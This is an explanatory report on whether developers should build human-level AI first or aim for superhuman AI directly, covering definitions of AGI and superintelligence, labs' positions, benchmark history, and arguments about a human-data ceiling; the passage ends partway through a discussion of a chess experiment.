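# Starting from human-level AI or building superhuman AI directly: the case for each

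## The two strategies and the three questions they combine

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all tasks. Nobody has built one, though several companies say they intend to, and researchers disagree about whether to reach human-level AI first. One strategy is to build systems that match human ability, usually by training them on text and other data made by people, and then improve them until they surpass people. The other is to look for a purpose-built architecture, which is a design or learning method that its makers choose because they expect it to exceed human ability, without copying human behaviour or aiming for human level first.

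In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, describes the subject of what lies beyond human-level AI as moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and questions of governance. Investors have also become interested. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 independent laboratories that opened over two years and together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial.

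### Human-level AI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), provides a usable pair of definitions. It defines human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a system roughly as intelligent as a single person. More concretely, such a system performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median is a low bar for any one task, but it is hard for one system to reach it on most tasks. Current models have a jagged profile, already beating people at many tasks and failing at others. Genewein and colleagues infer that the first human-level AI will be superhuman at many tasks when it first meets the definition.

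Their bar for superintelligence (ASI) is much higher. The system must have superhuman ability across virtually all domains of human interest. That rules out AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, since each excels in a single domain. They ask for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, which is at least 100,000 years of expert labour. The system should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology and learning of 2010, because with unlimited tools they could build a superintelligence first and give it the task.

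There is a wide gap between the two definitions. A system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks but does not exceed them would fall in this gap, and Genewein and colleagues allow that it too is arguably a form of superintelligence. They can leave the boundaries loose because they treat intelligence as a continuum, with a theoretical upper limit that real systems can only approach.

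Other organisations use the same words differently. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find no agreed definition of AGI and compare the companies' versions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Google defines it as a system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Microsoft describes it as the point at which AI can match people at all tasks. A system that only matched people could meet Google's definition but not OpenAI's, which requires it to outperform them.

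The meaning of "superintelligence" is no more settled. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. In a late 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he accepted a definition of superintelligence as a mind that can learn to do every job, even if it starts out knowing how to do none. Such a system might fall far short of DeepMind's bar when it first starts work.

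### How the systems learn

In pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict large amounts of data, most of it text that people wrote. To predict the next word of a proof or a recipe well, the network has to learn a lot about proofs and recipes. Sutskever said in his interview with Patel that the method's strengths are that data is plentiful and developers don't need to think hard about which data to include. Its limit, he said, is that the data will run out.

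Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. In the plain version that Sutskever described, a model takes thousands of steps towards a solution, a grader scores the result, and that score is the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until it proposes a solution, so long tasks require a lot of computing for little learning. One remedy is a value function, a learned estimate of how well an attempt is going before it ends. It lets a program detect a mistake early, just as a chess player who has lost a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game.

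Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. The opponent gets stronger as the system does, so the practice stays hard enough to be useful. The method suits games because the rules determine who has won. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, without studying human games.

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning during use without losing what it learned before. Today's language models mostly can't do this. Training sets a model's weights, the numerical values that determine its answers, and the weights then stay fixed. A document a user supplies sits in a temporary window that disappears when the conversation ends, as Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) explains. Simply continuing to train the model on new material causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites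 old. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed consider the problem "totally curable" with an algorithm of their own.

Developers usually combine these methods by pretraining a model on human data and then applying reinforcement learning. Sutskever told Patel that companies now seem to use more computing for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though he based this on Twitter posts. If he is right, a model "trained on human data" may have learned much of its skill through its own trial and error, and the contrast between learning from human data and learning from experience is already a matter of degree.

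### What the two sides claim

People who favor starting from human-level AI argue that human-made data already contains much of what a general system needs, and that learning from it is the best-tested way to achieve broad ability. They expect that once such a system can do an AI researcher's work, it will help build systems that surpass people. Many also argue that this path is safer, because a succession of weaker systems gives developers and the public time to notice and correct failures.

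Proponents of building superhuman AI directly argue that a system built on human knowledge inherits the limits of that knowledge, and that a system that learned from its own experience would escape them. They see human ability as one point on a longer scale and think that trying to match it may lead to the wrong design.

The two strategies can be combined. Genewein and colleagues list four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more scale, a technical paradigm shift, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. They expect that several could happen at once. A purpose-built architecture would count as a paradigm shift, and it could arrive after human-level AI, perhaps with that AI's help.

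### Target, starting material and release

The two strategies combine three questions that a developer can answer separately. The first is whether to aim initially for human-level or superhuman ability. The second is whether the system starts by learning from human data or from its own experience. The third is whether to release a series of increasingly capable systems or release nothing until the superintelligence is ready, which people in the field call a straight shot.

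With two answers to each question there are eight combinations, and real projects already use several of them. AlphaGo was meant to beat the best players in the world, but it learned first from records of human games and only then from self-play. AlphaZero had the same goal and learned without human games. Sutskever's proposed learner, which would pick up a trade on the job about as a person does, combines a roughly human standard of learning with experience gained after release. A company could also combine human data with a straight shot by pretraining a language model on the whole internet, improving it in private until it far surpassed people, and only then letting anyone use it. Another could train agents only on their own experience and sell each weak version along the way.

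The three questions should be kept apart because evidence about one may not settle the others. If human data does cap what a system can reach, that would be a reason to change the starting material, but it would leave open whether to release in stages and whether human level is a useful goal along the way. Likewise, an argument that staged release is safer doesn't settle whether the released systems should learn from text. AlphaZero shows what self-play can do in a board game, but its success has no bearing on when a company should publish.

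In practice, the answers to the three questions affect each other. A company that depends on sales needs products, which leads it to work in stages, while a laboratory with patient investors can wait to release one.

### Where the main actors stand

OpenAI and Anthropic are the standard examples of combining human data with staged release. In *AI #195*, a November 2026 newsletter, Zvi lists Claude Fable 5.2 as a recent Anthropic release and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as new OpenAI models. Patel, paraphrasing the companies' reasoning to Sutskever, said they want to give the public weaker systems to get used to and prepare for. This report classifies Anthropic this way based on that paraphrase and the company's record of releases.

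OpenAI recently qualified its target in *People must remain in control of the future*, published after the company paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. It still wants to build smarter AI, but it now asks for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people. Those limits could move as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. It also wants developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development 'Limits'* reports a matching proposal from Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who would set the common limits partly by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and a lower score means better prediction. It is an odd measure for OpenAI to use, because the company's charter defines AGI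 by comparison with human workers and a perplexity score doesn't take into account what people can do.

On its website, as Singh quotes it, SSI promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Sutskever was less firm when Patel asked whether the straight shot was still the plan. He answered "Maybe", and said that he had come to place more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance. His starting material is less clear. In August 2026 Globes reported, citing an investor, that the company would launch a first language model within days, and that some experts believed the model could update its own weights while reading. Much of that report is rumour, but if it is accurate, SSI has kept language as its material and changed the way its model learns.

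David Silver, who played a central part in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he considers large language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge, and he wants a system that discovers knowledge for itself through reinforcement learning. In September 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) described a $5 billion company that still wanted to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

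Sutton agrees with Silver about what to start from. Their 2025 paper, as summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, predicted that agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning primarily from experience. Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with Javed to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital reports that he thinks language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed also reject synthetic data because they think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations of it need constant updating.

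The placement of Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, is the least certain. His programme centres on world models, which are learned models of how an environment changes that a system uses to predict the results of its actions. *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, lists AMI Labs, a company linked to LeCun, among Silver's competitors in the pursuit of superintelligent AI. "Superintelligent" is the site's word, and LeCun might not use it.

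In the table a dash marks a question on which the evidence is too thin to assign an answer.

| Actor | Target | Starting material | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Rising levels of ability; OpenAI wants a limit on how far superintelligence exceeds people | Human data, then reinforcement learning | In stages |
| Safe Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Probably language, with learning during use | Perhaps only at the end |
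| Ineffable Intelligence | Superintelligence | The system's own experience | — |
| Yann LeCun | Superhuman ability, by a press description | Material for learning world models | — |
| Richard Sutton | Superhuman ability | The agent's own experience, without a break | — |

Nobody in the table proposes stopping at human level. They disagree about the target only in whether human level should be a goal along the way, which depends on whether it is a real stage in AI development.

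## Whether human level is a meaningful stage

Human level might be a real stage because it is a special point on the scale of intelligence, or because something in the world changes when AI systems reach it. Theory and the record of past systems give little support to the first idea. The second has a stronger case, though it concerns particular kinds of work, above all research, more than intelligence in general.

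### A scale with no mark for people

The best-known definition of intelligence for any possible agent comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

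The agent, π (pi), is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action, so π could be a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ (mu), is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of the next observation and reward. The agent's goal is to collect reward, so each environment sets its own task. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of the weighted rewards.

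The weight, 2 to the power −K(μ), halves with every extra bit in the environment's description. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description about one in a million. Perfect performance in the simpler environment therefore adds as much to the score as perfect performance in 1,024 of the more complex ones. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who has to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

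Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher than Deep Blue, and higher still if it remembers two steps back or plans two steps ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score.

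Legg and Hutter couldn't say where people would rank on their measure of intelligence. They expected a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain handles information from the human senses, and they wondered whether people would score especially high compared with some learning algorithms. Their formula doesn't refer to people, and nothing sets a person's score apart from those just above and below it on the scale from zero to AIXI's maximum. The measure inspired Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, to treat intelligence as a continuum. They also think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one considers collectives of AI systems.

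The Legg-Hutter measure has limits as evidence. Nobody can compute its complexity term, K, exactly, and the ranking of two agents can change with the choice of reference machine, the abstract computer used to measure program length. A scale can also lack a special mark where something important happens, as the Kelvin scale does at 373 kelvin, where water boils. The measure is a good reason to doubt that human level is a landmark in intelligence itself, but it leaves open whether reaching that level would have special effects.

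### Jagged profiles

A single score also hides how uneven real systems are. Suppose human performance is 1 on each of ten tasks, and a system scores 3 on eight of them and 0.2 on the other two. Its mean score is (8 × 3 + 2 × 0.2) / 10, or 2.44.

Whether this system is human-level depends on the definition. If a score of 1 is the median person's performance, the system already meets Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, but it fails any definition that requires human performance on all tasks. If its developers raised the two weak scores to 1, it would be at or above human level on every task for the first time. Its mean score would then be 2.6, because it is already three times as good as people at most of the tasks. The change would fill the gaps in an already superhuman system, and its abilities would not resemble a person's before or after.

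An earlier version may have scored 1.2 on the eight strong tasks and 0.2 on the two weak ones, where 1 is human level. Its average would have been 1, but it would have done poorly at a job involving the two weak tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept that if intelligence forms a single scale, a system must pass human level on its way up, whatever path it takes. But they argue that any such scale would be arbitrary, because there are too many possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them.

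The ten-task example supports them, since the same results from the first system give different scores depending on how they are combined. If the two weak tasks carry 72 per cent of the weight, the system's mean falls from 2.44 to 0.98, just below human level. An equally weighted geometric mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, gives 1.75. Someone who thinks a system is only as good as its worst skill would give it 0.2.

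Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people revise it when machines meet it, as they did with chess. They consider it unprincipled because it measures general intelligence by one species' strengths and weaknesses, when apes presumably have general intelligence too. They also discuss what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls strict AGI, a system that behaves indistinguishably from a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. Today's chatbots would have to get worse at some things to qualify. Developers have no obvious reason to make them worse, and Schneider warns that people who wait for strict AGI as a sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard.

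How to weight different tasks is less of a problem for defining superhuman ability than for defining human level. A system that outscored people on every task would also outscore them overall, whatever the weighting, though people could still disagree about which tasks to include. Superintelligence, defined as better performance on virtually every task, is therefore a clearer target than human level in this one respect, which modestly supports the case for aiming at it directly.

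### Whether people are general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that human abilities are narrow. If they are right, human level would be a strange target for AI even if it could be defined precisely.

Goldfeder and colleagues start from evolution, which shaped people to survive in the physical world. The skills that come most easily to people are the ones that mattered for survival, not necessarily the simplest ones. Walking is easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is the other way round, which is known as Moravec's paradox. According to the paper, people who call human intelligence general usually mean either that an average educated person can do many kinds of things, or that people can specialise in any task they choose. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims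 define generality by what people happen to be able to do. Against the first, they point out that the average person cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven.

Goldfeder and colleagues dispute the idea that people can specialise in anything, and their main example is Magnus Carlsen. Many people consider him the greatest chess player of all time, so his play shows about how well a human can adapt to chess. Yet computers play far better, and writing a program that does so is no longer particularly difficult. The researchers conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards. They add that many animals have abilities, such as echolocation, that people cannot match.

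LeCun had made the argument less formally in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he dismissed the concept on a podcast and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that he was "just plain incorrect". Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. As Goldfeder and colleagues report the objection, LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in all computable environments, which nobody claims people have. The objection holds that a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer that can carry out any computation, and so could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data.

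Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately like Turing machines in this respect. Even if they are, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

The point about finite resources is a good but limited answer to Hassabis and Musk. With unlimited time and paper, Carlsen could work through a chess program's calculations by hand and play its moves, but that doesn't make him as good as the program in a real game.

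The point about the sliver of possible problems applies to machines as well as people, though. Consider a rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 100 switches. There are about 10^30 combinations, and a typical rule of this kind has no description much shorter than a complete list of its answers. No brain or computer could store that list. By this standard every physical system is extremely narrow, so the argument gives no reason to think that people are narrower than the machines that might replace them. The argument also counts all problems equally, when almost all of them are patternless and of no interest to anyone. Legg and Hutter's weighting was meant to deal with this. Goldfeder and colleagues can accept that machines are narrow too, since they think that AI should specialise.

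The chess example is also a weaker objection than it looks, because people wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. People can get good at things their brains do badly by building tools. This ability is why Genewein and colleagues limit their human experts to the technology of 2010, and it is a kind of generality that bats and chess programs lack. Carlsen's case does show that the best human performance can be far below what is possible, so it doesn't indicate where a designer should stop.

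"Human level" is also ambiguous because it could refer to what a system can do or to how well it learns. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do much less, is as intelligent as an adult. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI partly by whether they require a system to do tasks or to be able to learn them, and they would judge systems by how fast they learn. LeCun holds a similar view of current language models. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he says that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and that accumulated knowledge doesn't count. A language model could be far above human level in what it knows and far below it in how it learns on the job, so whether it counts as human-level AI depends on which is measured.

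### How long AI took to cross the human range

If the range of human intelligence is wide, AI systems might spend years within it, and human level would at least be a long stage of development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that the range is narrow, in which case AI would cross it quickly. He argues that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein is small on the full scale of minds, and that people think it large only because they spend their lives comparing themselves with one another.

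Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human level, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by the research group AI Impacts. The paper uses Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against each other. A beginner rates around 800, and a program reached about that level in 1957. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall. In 2006 the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, higher than any person had achieved by 2020.

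AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go, from some time before 1987 to AlphaGo's victory over the top-ranked player in 2017, according to Grace (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Grace (2020) estimates that English draughts took about 38 years. In the video game StarCraft, programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

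AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a contest in which a program had five guesses at what a picture contained. Five untrained people who tried the task had a median error rate of 19 per cent. A neural network reached 15.3 per cent in 2012, and another reached 4.5 per cent in 2015, slightly better than the 5.1 per cent of the better of two trained human annotators. But people don't compete at labelling pictures, and a talented and practised person might have done better than that annotator.

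| Task | AI at beginner level | AI at or above the top human standard | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | About 2019 | About 21 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

There is also no sign in the chess figures that programs slowed down or sped up as they passed the best human players. Programs gained about 2,100 rating points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year. In the 14 years after passing people, they gained another 656 points, or 47 a year, and the best program reached 3558 by July 2020. The comparison is rough, because the early ratings are poorly sourced and human and machine ratings come from separate lists.

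AI's progress through the human range can look gradual when measured from beginner level but sudden when measured from professional level. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes Go programs as taking twenty years to go from losing to children, even with a large handicap in the program's favour, to beating everyone. It took them only six months to go from never having won a professional game to beating one of the world's best players.

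The games are evidence against the claim that the human range is narrow on every task, but they are weak evidence about a general system. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that the best-documented cases are board games, and that general intelligence may behave differently because training might matter less to it than to chess. It also rejects a popular argument on the other side, that people's brains are so alike that the step from a mediocre mind to a brilliant one must be easy for engineers. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but it doesn't follow that adding a random part would make it better. Likewise, some of the differences between people may come from harmful mutations, which would be little help to an engineer trying to improve a mind that already works well.

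AI has improved faster on newer tests. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best AI model's score at 0.50 per cent. The foundation then reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. Whether AI had reached human level therefore depended on the set-up, even for one model on one test on one day. The six months also aren't comparable with the 49 years for chess, because the ARC-AGI-3 scores follow AI from near-total failure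 towards full marks, not from the level of the weakest human player to that of the best.

For much of what AI now does, nobody has measured the range of human performance. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and another that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Either feat would be impressive for a single programmer, but no rating list exists on which to place them. Forecasts of how long a general system would stay within the human range therefore have to rest on other evidence.

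### Human level as a functional threshold

The best defence of human level as a meaningful stage defines it by what a system can do rather than by a point on a scale. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), a companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, takes this approach. It mostly avoids the phrase "human-level intelligence" because the phrase could mean several things, and it notes that there was no exact day on which programs began to play human-level chess. But in its view, some combination of abilities allowed people, and not chimpanzees, to build rockets and cities, and an AI system with the same abilities would matter a great deal, whatever its score on other tasks.

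Research is the most important case, because recursive self-improvement depends on it. Genewein and colleagues say the effects would arguably be largest if AI could do all AI research. They expect smaller effects earlier, and think it plausible that today's models already contribute by producing better training data for their successors. So the process begins gradually, but the ten-task example shows why there may still be a sharp change near the end.

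Suppose the ten tasks are steps in one research project, each takes a person a day, and the scores measure speed. A person finishes the project in ten days. The jagged system, working alone, needs 12.7 days, because its two weak steps take five days each. If a person does those two steps, the project takes 4.7 days, including two days of the person's work. With this help, 1,000 researchers can complete 500 projects a day, compared with 100 by themselves. If the developers then raise the two weak scores to 1, a project still takes 4.7 days, but no step needs a person. The number of projects is then limited only by how many copies of the system the available computers can run, rather than by the number of researchers.

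In this example the last improvement raises the system's average score only from 2.44 to 2.6, yet it removes the limit that people placed on the work. Real research is less tidy, because some steps depend on experiments that take the same time whoever runs them, and a system that is merely adequate at choosing which question to study might waste a lot of computing. But in any work where a few weak skills hold back many strong ones, the important change comes when the last necessary skill becomes good enough, which often means about as good as the people who now do the job.

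Matching human AI researchers differs from reaching human-level AI in the usual sense. The median person can't do AI research, so a system could reach median human performance on most cognitive tasks and still be of little use for it. A system could also become an excellent researcher while remaining worse than most people at cooking or comforting a friend. Wanting AI to help build its successors gives developers a reason to match human researchers in the skills that research requires, but no reason to match people in everything else.

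## Whether systems trained on human data can pass human level

A developer who builds human-level AI first is counting on being able to improve it afterwards. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the reasoning behind this expectation. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. His argument for getting from the one to the other runs:

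1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method that produced AI will yield AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

"Soon" here means within decades. An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Given that definition, the second and third steps follow almost automatically, so the argument depends on the claim that whatever method gets AI to human level will be extendible.

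Some methods of producing human-level intelligence can't be extended to produce more than that. Biological reproduction is one example, since, as Chalmers points out, better sex would not produce geniuses. Brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar problem. Once the copy behaves like the original person, making it more accurate will not make it more intelligent. Emulations might run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and researchers might modify them, but the extra intelligence would then come from those changes rather than from better copying. Chalmers is more optimistic about direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers could improve a learning or evolutionary algorithm and run it for longer. He would also accept a method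 that can't itself be extended but soon helps people find one that can.

The argument could still fail if people are as intelligent as anything can be, if there is no easy way to get from minds like ours to more intelligent ones, or if the human ability to create intelligence happens to stop at human level. Chalmers finds these possibilities implausible but doesn't rule them out.

Pretraining is hard to place among his examples. It is machine learning, which he expects to be extendible, but its aim resembles emulation, because the network learns to predict what people write. If a better predictor were only a better copy of a person, pretraining would stop being extendible at about human level, where developers most need it to continue.

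Predicting human text perfectly would take more knowledge than the people who wrote it had. For example, a chemist can report the melting point of a new compound by reading a thermometer, but a model that predicted the number would have to know some chemistry that the chemist did not. Perfect prediction, the goal of pretraining, therefore requires well above human ability. It is unclear how close training can bring a real network to that goal, because the network can also lower its average error by getting better at predicting much easier words.

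### The argument for a ceiling

People who believe in a human-data ceiling think that the limit comes from the data, and that a larger network or a longer training run would not remove it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train the system to match human output.
2. Human output contains only the concepts that people already have.
3. Forming new concepts requires contact with the world, which text does not provide.
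4. So a system trained on human output cannot go beyond human concepts.

The conclusion allows for a system with superhuman speed, memory and breadth. A model that had read every medical journal might diagnose rare diseases better than any doctor while using only categories doctors already use.

Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier, and they leave open whether it is real. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with the content restricted to the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Today's models have concepts such as force and causality because people extracted them from observation over thousands of years and wrote them down. On this view,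 AI has been improving so quickly on tests because the tests cover what people already understand, and progress might slow where human knowledge ends.

To go further, a system would have to form stable new concepts from raw sensor data and then check them against reality. Genewein and colleagues call this need to check the embodied bottleneck. An AI system could propose a new biological mechanism in seconds, but testing it would still take as long as the cells took to grow. If the bottleneck is real, AI might improve only at the pace of laboratory science, however many computers its developers bought.

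The thought experiment sets a very high bar. Nobody alive in 1680 could have reasoned to general relativity either, and people needed more than two centuries and many new observations to reach it. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step that a person took from the same material. Newton's library contained Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which Kepler had drawn from decades of measurements. Text can record much of what other people have observed, so a system might find a new concept in it without making its own observations.

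The philosophical case for the barrier comes from Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report. He argues that computation cannot discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) sets out his framework, in which computation is a description that an agent imposes on a physical system. This agent, the "mapmaker", decides which physical states count as inputs, outputs and steps.

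Even if Lerchner is right about this, it is hard to see how it would limit what a machine can do. A pocket calculator lights up the same segments whether or not anyone is there to read them as a number. A system whose output led engineers to a better battery would be useful even if it had no experiences and people supplied all the meaning. Chalmers dealt with related objections from John Searle and Ned Block by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. By that measure, anyone arguing for the barrier has to point to things that models fail to do.

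Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that generative AI lacks a mechanism for abduction, the invention of new explanations. He thinks it has mastered induction, which he treats as finding statistical patterns, and is rapidly getting good at deduction. Drawing on a letter by Einstein, he describes discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. His main example is general relativity, which Einstein developed with little data to guide him.

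If so, the example counts against the premise that new concepts require new observations of the world. Einstein could read about the oddity in Mercury's orbit in the published literature, and so could a model. Zahavy thinks models lack a way to generate the right hypothesis from what is already published. Giving a model cameras and a laboratory wouldn't necessarily fix this, but a better way of searching through hypotheses might, even without them.

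Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could get past the barrier because a large collective of human-level systems might be superintelligent even if no member were. That would work if the members were only slow to form new concepts. If they could not form new concepts from data at all, a million of them would combine existing concepts faster without adding new ones.

### Language models with a historical cutoff

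Several developers have built models like the one in the thought experiment, but trained them on much less text. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its makers knew of no larger model of this kind. GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was first trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version, its developer then trained it further on physics texts and with reinforcement learning.

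*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well such models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates. It uses bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. A byte is roughly one English letter, and a lower figure means better prediction.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
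| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 1.650 | 1.960 | 1.19 |
| GPT-1900 (base) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 1.455 | 2.038 | 1.40 |
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie (base) | 1930 | 13 billion | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2023 | 8 billion | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Every model is worse at predicting text from after its cutoff, but these figures don't measure a model's ability to form new concepts. Later text contains new names, events and phrases, and a model could understand physics well and still fail to predict the name "Sputnik". Llama, a modern model from Meta, has almost the same ratio as GPT-1900. TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest ratio but isn't the best predictor. Its ratio is low partly because its predictions were already poor before the cutoff.

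A better test would give a model the puzzles that physicists faced in 1900 and see whether it proposed anything like their solutions. The developer would have to keep all later physics out of the training text, which is difficult because even one modern preface to a Victorian textbook could reveal a solution. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* mentions that the standard GPT-1900 base includes some data from after 1900, and the developer made a separate version without it.

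Success in a clean test would be strong evidence against the barrier, but failure would be much weaker evidence for it, because these models are small and trained on little text by modern standards. A model of the same size trained on text up to 2023 would probably do poorly at physics too.

### Models that outplay the players they learned from

In pretraining, developers train a system to match human output, but an experiment with chess shows that this does not necessarily limit the system to the level of the people it learned from.

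In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in human chess games from Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received the games as text, without a board, rules or ratings. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

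The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, well above those of all the players whose games they had learned from. They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as it predicts people would. Close to 0, it nearly always plays the move to which it gives the highest probability.

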